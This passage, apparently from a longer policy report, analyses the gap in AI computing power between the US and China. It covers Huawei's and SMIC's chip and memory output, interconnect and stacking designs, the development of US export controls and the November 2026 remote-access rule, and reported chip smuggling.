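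The Chinese state could make up part of the difference. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a network of data centres by 2028, with Chinese-made chips making up 80% of the total. The whole plan would cost about 40% of what the four American companies meant to spend in 2026. China would also have to find the chips, and export controls limit its supply. Everlyn and colleagues describe a market with both many empty data centres and a shortage of AI capacity.

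### What would change the ratio by 2028

IFP expects the computing power available to Chinese companies to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e in 2027. About 65% of it would come from American-designed chips. Rented capacity would grow fastest, from 1 million to 2.8 million. China's total would nearly double, but the world's stock would grow 2.6-fold if it kept its recent pace.

The table shows how much a few changes would matter. It starts from 37.5 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2026, which is 75% of the higher world estimate.

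| Assumption | American total divided by Chinese total |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 8 |
| End of 2027, IFP's forecast for China and 2.6-fold American growth | 11 |
| The same, but China rents no more than in 2026 | 14 |
| The same as IFP's forecast, plus 3 million H200 chips for China | 8 |
| IFP's forecast for China, but American companies add only as much as in 2026 | 7 |

Two of these changes depend on American policy. Nvidia has begun to limit what its partners abroad can rent to Chinese customers, with a 51% quota for everyone else, as Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. IFP made its forecast before Nvidia introduced this limit. Since January 2026, Washington has considered applications to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip with about the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory. Three million H200s would exceed what China could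 make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In the table, that many H200s only keep the ratio where it is, and IFP's forecast may already include some of them. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes two courses for Washington, deals with Beijing or strict enforcement, but considers something in between more likely.

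American growth could also slow. Companies that already spend more than their operations bring in need lenders and shareholders to keep funding them. If these companies only repeated their 2026 purchases in 2027, China would gain on them slightly. A war or blockade around Taiwan would slow American growth more, because nearly all the new American chips pass through the island.

Chinese factories are unlikely to shift the ratio much by then. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's own supply, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

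## Can China make enough chips of its own?

China can probably make enough chips of its own to train and run a model like the leading ones of 2026, but far too few to match the United States. Its biggest shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the memory maker CXMT is only starting to produce. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures processors for Huawei.

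### How an AI chip is made

A chip factory prints circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. A *lithography* machine projects the pattern with light, and shorter wavelengths allow smaller transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, uses extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older ones and print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and can go wrong.

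Names such as "7 nm" are labels for process generations, so transistor density is a better comparison. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, and TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that found denser circuits than before but much lower energy efficiency than foreign rivals. China is trying to build its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them until after 2030.

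The factory then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, and some of them don't work. The share that work is the *yield*. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reported yields below 50% for SMIC at 7 nm, against 90% for TSMC. Large dies do worse because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

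The dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, are about 665 mm², and those in its successor, the Ascend 950, are about 400 mm². If 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone processors work, then at the same defect rate only about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, and about 35% of dies the size of the 950's. Huawei probably made the new dies smaller to improve yields, even though this left the 950 slower on paper than the 910C.

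SMIC has little capacity to spare. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for its 7 nm-class lines, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter.

Memory is harder still. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack of HBM. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, but only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E (an advanced type of HBM) is usable, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). About 70% of the HBM3E made by SK Hynix, the Korean market leader, is usable. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, and Samsung already sells the generation after HBM3E. CXMT is starting production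 anyway because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory. Some buy it through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, and Huawei and three other companies have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%.

CXMT has money to expand. Its third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But much of that came from high prices for ordinary memory, so the company has a reason not to move too many wafers to HBM.

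To package an AI chip, a factory connects the processor dies and the HBM through a piece of silicon with fine wiring. China is comparatively strong at packaging, because Chinese firms such as JCET have packaged chips for the rest of the world for decades. Large AI packages are still risky to make, because one failure wastes all the expensive parts inside.

Finally, programmers need software that turns a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN, which is more than ten years younger. In 2025 developers complained that CANN crashed often and had poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia without completing a run. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA. Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who tested an Ascend 950 themselves, disagree.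 In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026), they called Huawei's software and tools mature and well developed, thanks partly to DeepSeek's engineers.

### Huawei's output in 2026

The most detailed estimate of what Huawei can make is Epoch AI's *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* (2026). It works out how many chips each source of memory could support and arrives at 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. An Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100 and a 910C about three quarters, so the total divides up roughly like this:

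| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce chips with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (880,000 H100e). It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, worth about 23 million H100e. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch's ranges most favourable to Huawei. Only about a seventh of Huawei's total comes from chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

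The 950PR version of Huawei's 950 chip has slow memory and is meant for processing prompts. A model processes many prompt tokens at once, so the chip can use each weight many times after fetching it, and slow memory is less of a limit. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT version, which is better at generating text and at training.

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred from a photograph and the chip's low memory speed that the 950PR has no HBM, but Shan and Patel describe the one they tested as having 128 gigabytes of it. If they are right, Huawei has more HBM than estimated. The smuggling figure is based on unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

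Analysts have underestimated Huawei before. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations' middle estimate for that year was 400,000 chips, and its very aggressive estimate was 800,000. The market researcher IDC later counted 812,000, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). But many of those chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled, so the higher count is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

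### From 2026 to 2030

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, without smuggling, Huawei can make only as many HBM chips as Chinese memory allows. Epoch forecasts that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It expects Huawei to get 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% later, as other Chinese designers claim more. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much.

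| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. Chinese memory production grows quickly, but Nvidia's chips get so much faster that the total gap only halves. In 2028 Huawei would make about 1 million H100e and Nvidia almost 100 million. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters for running copies of a model. Huawei could design chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more silicon from SMIC, which could become the new bottleneck.

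Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in a year, still only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028. In this rough calculation, Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 980, a chip without published specifications, will be eight times as fast as the 950.

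All these totals are based on the assumption that memory is the tightest limit. If SMIC's or the packaging firms' capacity runs out first, Huawei will make fewer chips. The estimates for Nvidia are also uncertain, because its main chip of 2028 could have anywhere from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte of memory. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead of Huawei through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations used a simpler method, multiplying assumed chip numbers by the speeds in the two companies' plans. It estimated that Huawei's output would be 1% of Nvidia's in 2027, or 2% if Huawei made 4 million chips.

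In September, Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward by nine months, to early 2027. The new chip should be twice as fast as the 950DT. But it will carry 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice the 950DT's maximum, so Huawei will get no more computing power from each gigabyte. As long as memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, the earlier launch will give it better chips but hardly any more total computing power.

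### Linking weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link 8,192 Ascend chips into one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. With B300s at about 2.5 H100e each, the Nvidia rack has about 180 H100e, compared with about 4,100 for a full SuperPoD. Huawei's system has 114 times as many chips but only 23 times the computing power, because Nvidia's chips are much stronger.

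The networks also differ. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can each send 900 gigabytes per second to the others at the same time without slowing one another down. Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group and connects eight groups. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, so outsiders can't tell how serious the congestion is.

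Nvidia's systems have a similar problem outside the rack, where the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second per chip. A SuperPoD could therefore be better for jobs that need more than 72 chips but exchange most of their data between neighbours. A good candidate is running a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides most of its parameters among many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Engineers can spread the experts across hundreds of chips that send each other very small messages. This works only if the software keeps the heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. A system of thousands of chips also has far more switches and optical parts that can fail.

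The machines Huawei has shown are smaller than the maximum size. The Atlas 950 it exhibited in July had 1,024 chips. Epoch AI lists the next model at 15,488 chips, but *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei announced a version with 4,096 in September. That version would have about as much computing power as a full SuperPoD while using half as many chips. Huawei says that new optical links let the system run twice as long between failures (华尔街见闻, *华为全联接大会*, 2026).

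### Stacking processors

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold twice as many transistors in the same area without better lithography. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the chip. Eventually, Huawei wants to stack memory on the processor too. Today data enters and leaves a die mainly through its edges, and doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. Memory stacked on top could send data through the die's whole surface.

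Huawei is starting with phone processors, which are small and produce little heat. It reports that folding increased the number of transistors per square millimetre by 54% this year. AI chips are much harder to fold. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all two-layer stacks will have two good dies. With 800 mm² dies and the same defect rate, only one or two stacks in a hundred would have two good dies, before counting any mistakes in joining them. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone processor.

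Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Nvidia is due to stack dies in 2028, and it can use a TSMC process about twice as dense as SMIC's. Stacking could still help China considerably, because Chinese firms have the packaging skills it requires and can still buy most of the bonding machines.

### Chinese chips at work

Ascends are already good enough to run a popular model. On December 1, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash, one of its lighter models, on Ascend 950s. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system handles substantial live traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, and the model typically began to answer after 277 milliseconds. It then wrote about 138 tokens per second for each user, nearly three times the speed assumed earlier for one copy of a model.

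Stored results covered 97.2% of that input, so the chips had to process only the rest. Even so, each chip brought in about 118 yuan ($18) an hour at off-peak prices, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it could bring in that much in about seven weeks of full use, before electricity and other costs.

Huawei's Ascend chips compare less well with Nvidia's for training models than for running them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, where three to five Ascends match one Nvidia GB300. It estimates that training a frontier model takes eight to ten Ascends per GB300, because training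 depends more on raw speed and on constant communication across the cluster.

Chinese companies have nevertheless trained large models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them without having to go back to an earlier saved version. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and it learned from some 35 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so Cunningham estimates:

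6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The chips each had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which suggests they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. At plausible efficiency, the training run would have taken about a month. LongCat performs at the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it shows that such a cluster can complete a large run, but not that it can produce a leading model. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training.

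Huawei has competitors at home. Chinese companies, including Huawei, shipped about 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, 41% of the total, according to IDC. Alibaba's T-Head sold 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin sold about 116,000 each. These chips are hard to combine with Huawei's Ascends in one training run, but AI developers can use them to run experiments and serve customers, which frees Ascends for training. Huawei's competitors also need SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, so part of their growth comes from supplies that Huawei could have used.

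Chinese officials and companies are more optimistic than American analysts. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that in August 2025 Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, said Chinese hardware companies should already be able to get around most American restrictions on computing power. It also cites press reports that Huawei had three chip factories under construction and that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Industry observers quoted by Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, consider the switch to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. They may well be right, because a captive market gives Chinese firms money and practice. That doesn't mean the firms can meet demand, however, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply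 can't keep up.

### When Chinese chips would be enough

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Kimi K3, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in 49 days. That implies the chips do useful work at about 23% of their peak 16-bit speed, compared with the 35% assumed earlier for H100s. A Chinese developer therefore needs about 50% more H100e than a developer using H100s for the same job. The table applies the 23% rate to larger models, again assuming that a final run uses a tenth of the computing needed to develop the model.

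| Final training run | H100e to finish it in 100 days | H100e for a year of development, including the run | Earliest year with Chinese memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 51,000 | 140,000 | 2027 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 510,000 | 1.4 million | 2029 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.1 million | 14 million | 2031 or later |

Each year given is when enough chips would exist, so a finished model could come a year later. The years are based on interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2026, 2028 and 2030, using its optimistic case for 2030, and on the assumption that a single developer gets about a third of all the HBM-equipped Ascends made by then. In a market with dozens of developers, that would probably require a government order. If chips with foreign-made memory are included, a leading developer may already have enough for the smallest training run. According to a headline in HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei*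 (2026), DeepSeek is buying 160,000 Huawei chips. If they are 950s, they equal about 81,000 H100e and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine weeks.

Running the copies should be possible sooner. The Ascends made in 2026 with Chinese HBM could run about a million copies of a model that needs little computing power. A million copies of a model as demanding as today's best would take 1 million to 4 million H100e. Huawei's 2028 output is at the bottom of that range in computing speed, but it would have as much memory bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s. So China could probably run a million copies of such a model by 2028 or 2029.

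If a country of geniuses requires a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, China could build a small one with its own chips within about two years. If it requires 10²⁸ FLOP, Chinese chips alone will almost certainly not be enough this decade.

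## What do the US export controls forbid?

The United States bans few chip sales outright. It requires sellers to apply for a licence, so the effect of the controls depends on which applications officials approve. As of December 2026, they normally refuse to license sales of Nvidia's newest AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it wants to install them. They may approve exports of the older H200 to China. Since November 19, suppliers have also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies the use of more computing power than about 760 H100s provide.

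### Licences and how far they reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It classifies goods by their technical properties and sorts countries into groups. China, like Russia, Iran and North Korea, is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Officials apply a *presumption of denial* to most advanced AI chips going to that group, which means they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under *case-by-case review*, they have no default answer. BIS also keeps an Entity List of firms that need a licence for goods other buyers can get without one. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

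Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. In 2025, exporters began to doubt that the requirement still applied when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed it. BIS confirmed that it still applied in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31.

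TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and a chip that goes from there to Malaysia may never enter the United States. American law still covers it through the *foreign direct product rule*. Under this rule, a foreign-made item needs a US licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories all use some American tools. TSMC stopped making processors for Huawei in 2020 because of an earlier version of the rule. The version for advanced AI chips now applies to shipments to any country.

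### How the limits developed

The chip controls BIS introduced in October 2022 required an export licence for any chip that reached 4,800 TPP (peak speed times the bit length of the numbers) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the H100's computing speed, reduced its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result to China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

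A year later BIS dropped the test for links, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and added one for *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops a company from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20:

148 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 2,370 TPP

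2,370 TPP ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 2.9 TPP per mm²

A chip of that kind needed a licence if its TPP was at least 2,400 or its density was at least 3.2. The H20 stayed just below both limits. Neither test measured memory, which is the H20's strength.

In December 2024, BIS also began requiring licences for stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, which covered every kind then in production. Huawei could no longer legally buy HBM for its Ascend processors. The control didn't apply to memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could still sell H20s containing HBM.

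The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have given a small group of close allies nearly free access to chips and limited exports to more than 120 other countries. The standard national limit was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

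In April 2025 the US government also stopped sales of the H20 in China by informing Nvidia in a letter that the company needed a licence to sell the chip there. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all, and in August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Neither the chip nor the published limits changed between April and August.

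### The H200 and what China may buy now

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this on January 15 by introducing case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is just under the first limit.

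The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay chips for American customers or take factory capacity away from those chips. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application has to list remote users from China and several other countries. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

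That last condition could greatly limit sales to China. Nvidia could legally sell China three million H200s, the number that would keep the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at about eight to one through 2027, only if it had sold six million in the United States. Most American buyers now want newer chips, so the number of H200s allowed for China can't grow much.

Trump imposed the 25% payment as a tariff in a separate proclamation in January 2026. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax a chip when it arrives from Taiwan for testing. Chips used in American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on those that continue to China.

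| Product | TPP | Legal position for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips below all the limits | varies | Generally no licence needed, except for military users and firms on the Entity List |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | Licence needed since April 2025, and the government agreed to grant them that July |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | The same as for the H200 |
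| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | Denial presumed |
| Loose HBM stacks | not applicable | Licence needed, usually refused |

Downing reported in November that China's two sources of Nvidia computing power, legal cards and rented capacity, were both running short. The case-by-case policy doesn't guarantee a supply of H200s either. The government keeps individual licences confidential, and it could become much stricter or more generous without changing the rule.

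The policy also covers only exports from the United States to users in China. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its subsidiary in Malaysia, officials still presume that they will deny the license. On paper, the company has a better chance of getting the chips in Shanghai than in Malaysia, even though American inspectors have the least access in China.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. To limit this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It is an *interim final rule*, which applies at once while BIS takes comments afterwards, in this case until January 19, 2027.

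Officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) said they had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

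**The data-centre licence.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will give companies with headquarters in China, or elsewhere in group D:5, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit in hardware is:

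989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes far fewer of Nvidia's current chips to reach the limit: about 200 B300s, or fewer than three racks of 72. BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest TPP, and the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, which puts it at about 60,000 TPP. Counting each B300 as 2.5 H100e would put the limit at about 300 chips, or just over four racks.

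This limit is low compared with what it takes to build a leading model. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about twelve years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could run about 7,600 copies of a model that needs little compute, or between about 230 and 1,000 copies of one that needs as much as today's best. A Chinese start-up could still rent enough chips to run experiments or serve a modest number of customers without its provider needing a licence. Replacing the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would take more than 1,300 data centres, each just under the limit.

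Operators can't get around the limit just by dividing a cluster between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count as one if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. The law firm advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also recommends that the industry comment to BIS on the limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

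The licence requirement can also apply to chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre bought them for other customers and now wants to give Chinese companies more than the limit, it needs a licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement. Foreign goods are usually exempt from US export rules if only a small part of their value is American, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption doesn't apply to these servers.

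The rule has gaps as well. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. The exemption could help ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations and which rents large amounts of computing power abroad. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. The rule also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips that go into them.

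BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more generous than its policy on selling the same chips to the same companies. The rule could therefore work as a ban or as a registration system, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

Data centres that already give Chinese companies more than the limit must get a licence by the 90-day deadline of February 17, 2027 if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new chips.

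Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence while a Malaysian rival has to apply. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, the investment writer Gayed (2026) calls this advantage for American companies the most important part of the rule. An American company that rents more than the limit to Chinese customers from one of these countries is still subject to the data-centre requirement.

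BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under the export rules, which gives their governments a reason to cooperate.

**Chip factories and packagers.** Since January 2025, factories outside China have had to presume that any advanced processor they make is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted designer vouches for it or an approved packager confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). This presumption is meant to stop a front company from ordering dies for Huawei. The November rule gives designers in countries that face a chip licence requirement fewer ways to show that a chip is unrestricted.

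BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national limits and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The weights control would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which Kaplan puts below its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS also made claims in the November rule about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

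In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley concludes that before November 2026 the controls did not stop data centres from giving Chinese customers remote access. The main evidence is an opinion BIS issued in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules.

The 2023 licence requirement might apply to some chips that operators outside China buy to serve Chinese customers, because it covers chips "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are. If a Malaysian operator bought 10,000 chips to fill an order from one Chinese customer, an official could argue that the chips were for that customer and needed a licence when they were shipped. In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips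 they had, but only "until further notice".

Under the stricter reading, some suppliers would have broken the law years ago, while under Wiley's they need only make sure they have licences from now on. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

### Chipmaking tools and the allies

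The controls on chips would achieve less if China could buy the machines to make its own. Since October 2022, American companies have needed licences to supply tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. American citizens have also needed licences to help those factories, even with foreign equipment. But the United States doesn't make the most important machines. The leading lithography company, ASML, is Dutch, and Japan is strong in lithography, coating and cleaning equipment.

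The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's best machines of the previous generation, known as immersion machines, and a year later it added two older models. Japan introduced licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither government adopted the whole American system. SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers had also already bought many immersion machines.

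In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking tools. The United States exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls. American toolmakers complain that the exemption lets foreign competitors sell to Chinese factories that American companies can't supply. Officials in Washington could remove it, but that would overrule allies whose machines and engineers the United States can't replace.

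Taiwan matters more for chips than for chipmaking tools. Its factories already have to follow the American rules because they use American technology. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies to which exports require a licence.

### Bills in Congress

An administration can undo its predecessor's regulations, as happened with the Diffusion Rule, or reverse its own decisions within months, as happened with the H20. Some members of Congress want to put parts of the controls into law. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as "an important step".

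The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, including access to chips that never leave the United States. The November rule controls renting indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips. RASA would also remove much of the doubt that the 2009 opinion created.

The MATCH Act would press allies that make chipmaking tools, such as the Netherlands and Japan, to match American export controls on those tools. If their governments did not, it would apply American rules to their companies. This would close much of the gap between American and allied controls, but somewhat strain relations with those allies.

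Morales reported in mid-November that a bill was still pending in the Senate. If it has not passed both chambers by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

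## How much gets past the controls, and do they work?

Smugglers have probably brought between several hundred thousand and two million H100e of restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies rent about another million in foreign data centres. Even with these chips, Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. But the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, and critics argue that they also help Huawei.

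### Smuggled chips

The best-documented cases are small. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records on behalf of C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade. The records show that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. Trade records also showed 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Kondi counted only chips named in the documents, so the real trade is almost certainly much larger.

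In four American cases since 2025, prosecutors have described shell companies and false paperwork that moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). They probably didn't all stay there, though this doesn't show how many reached China.

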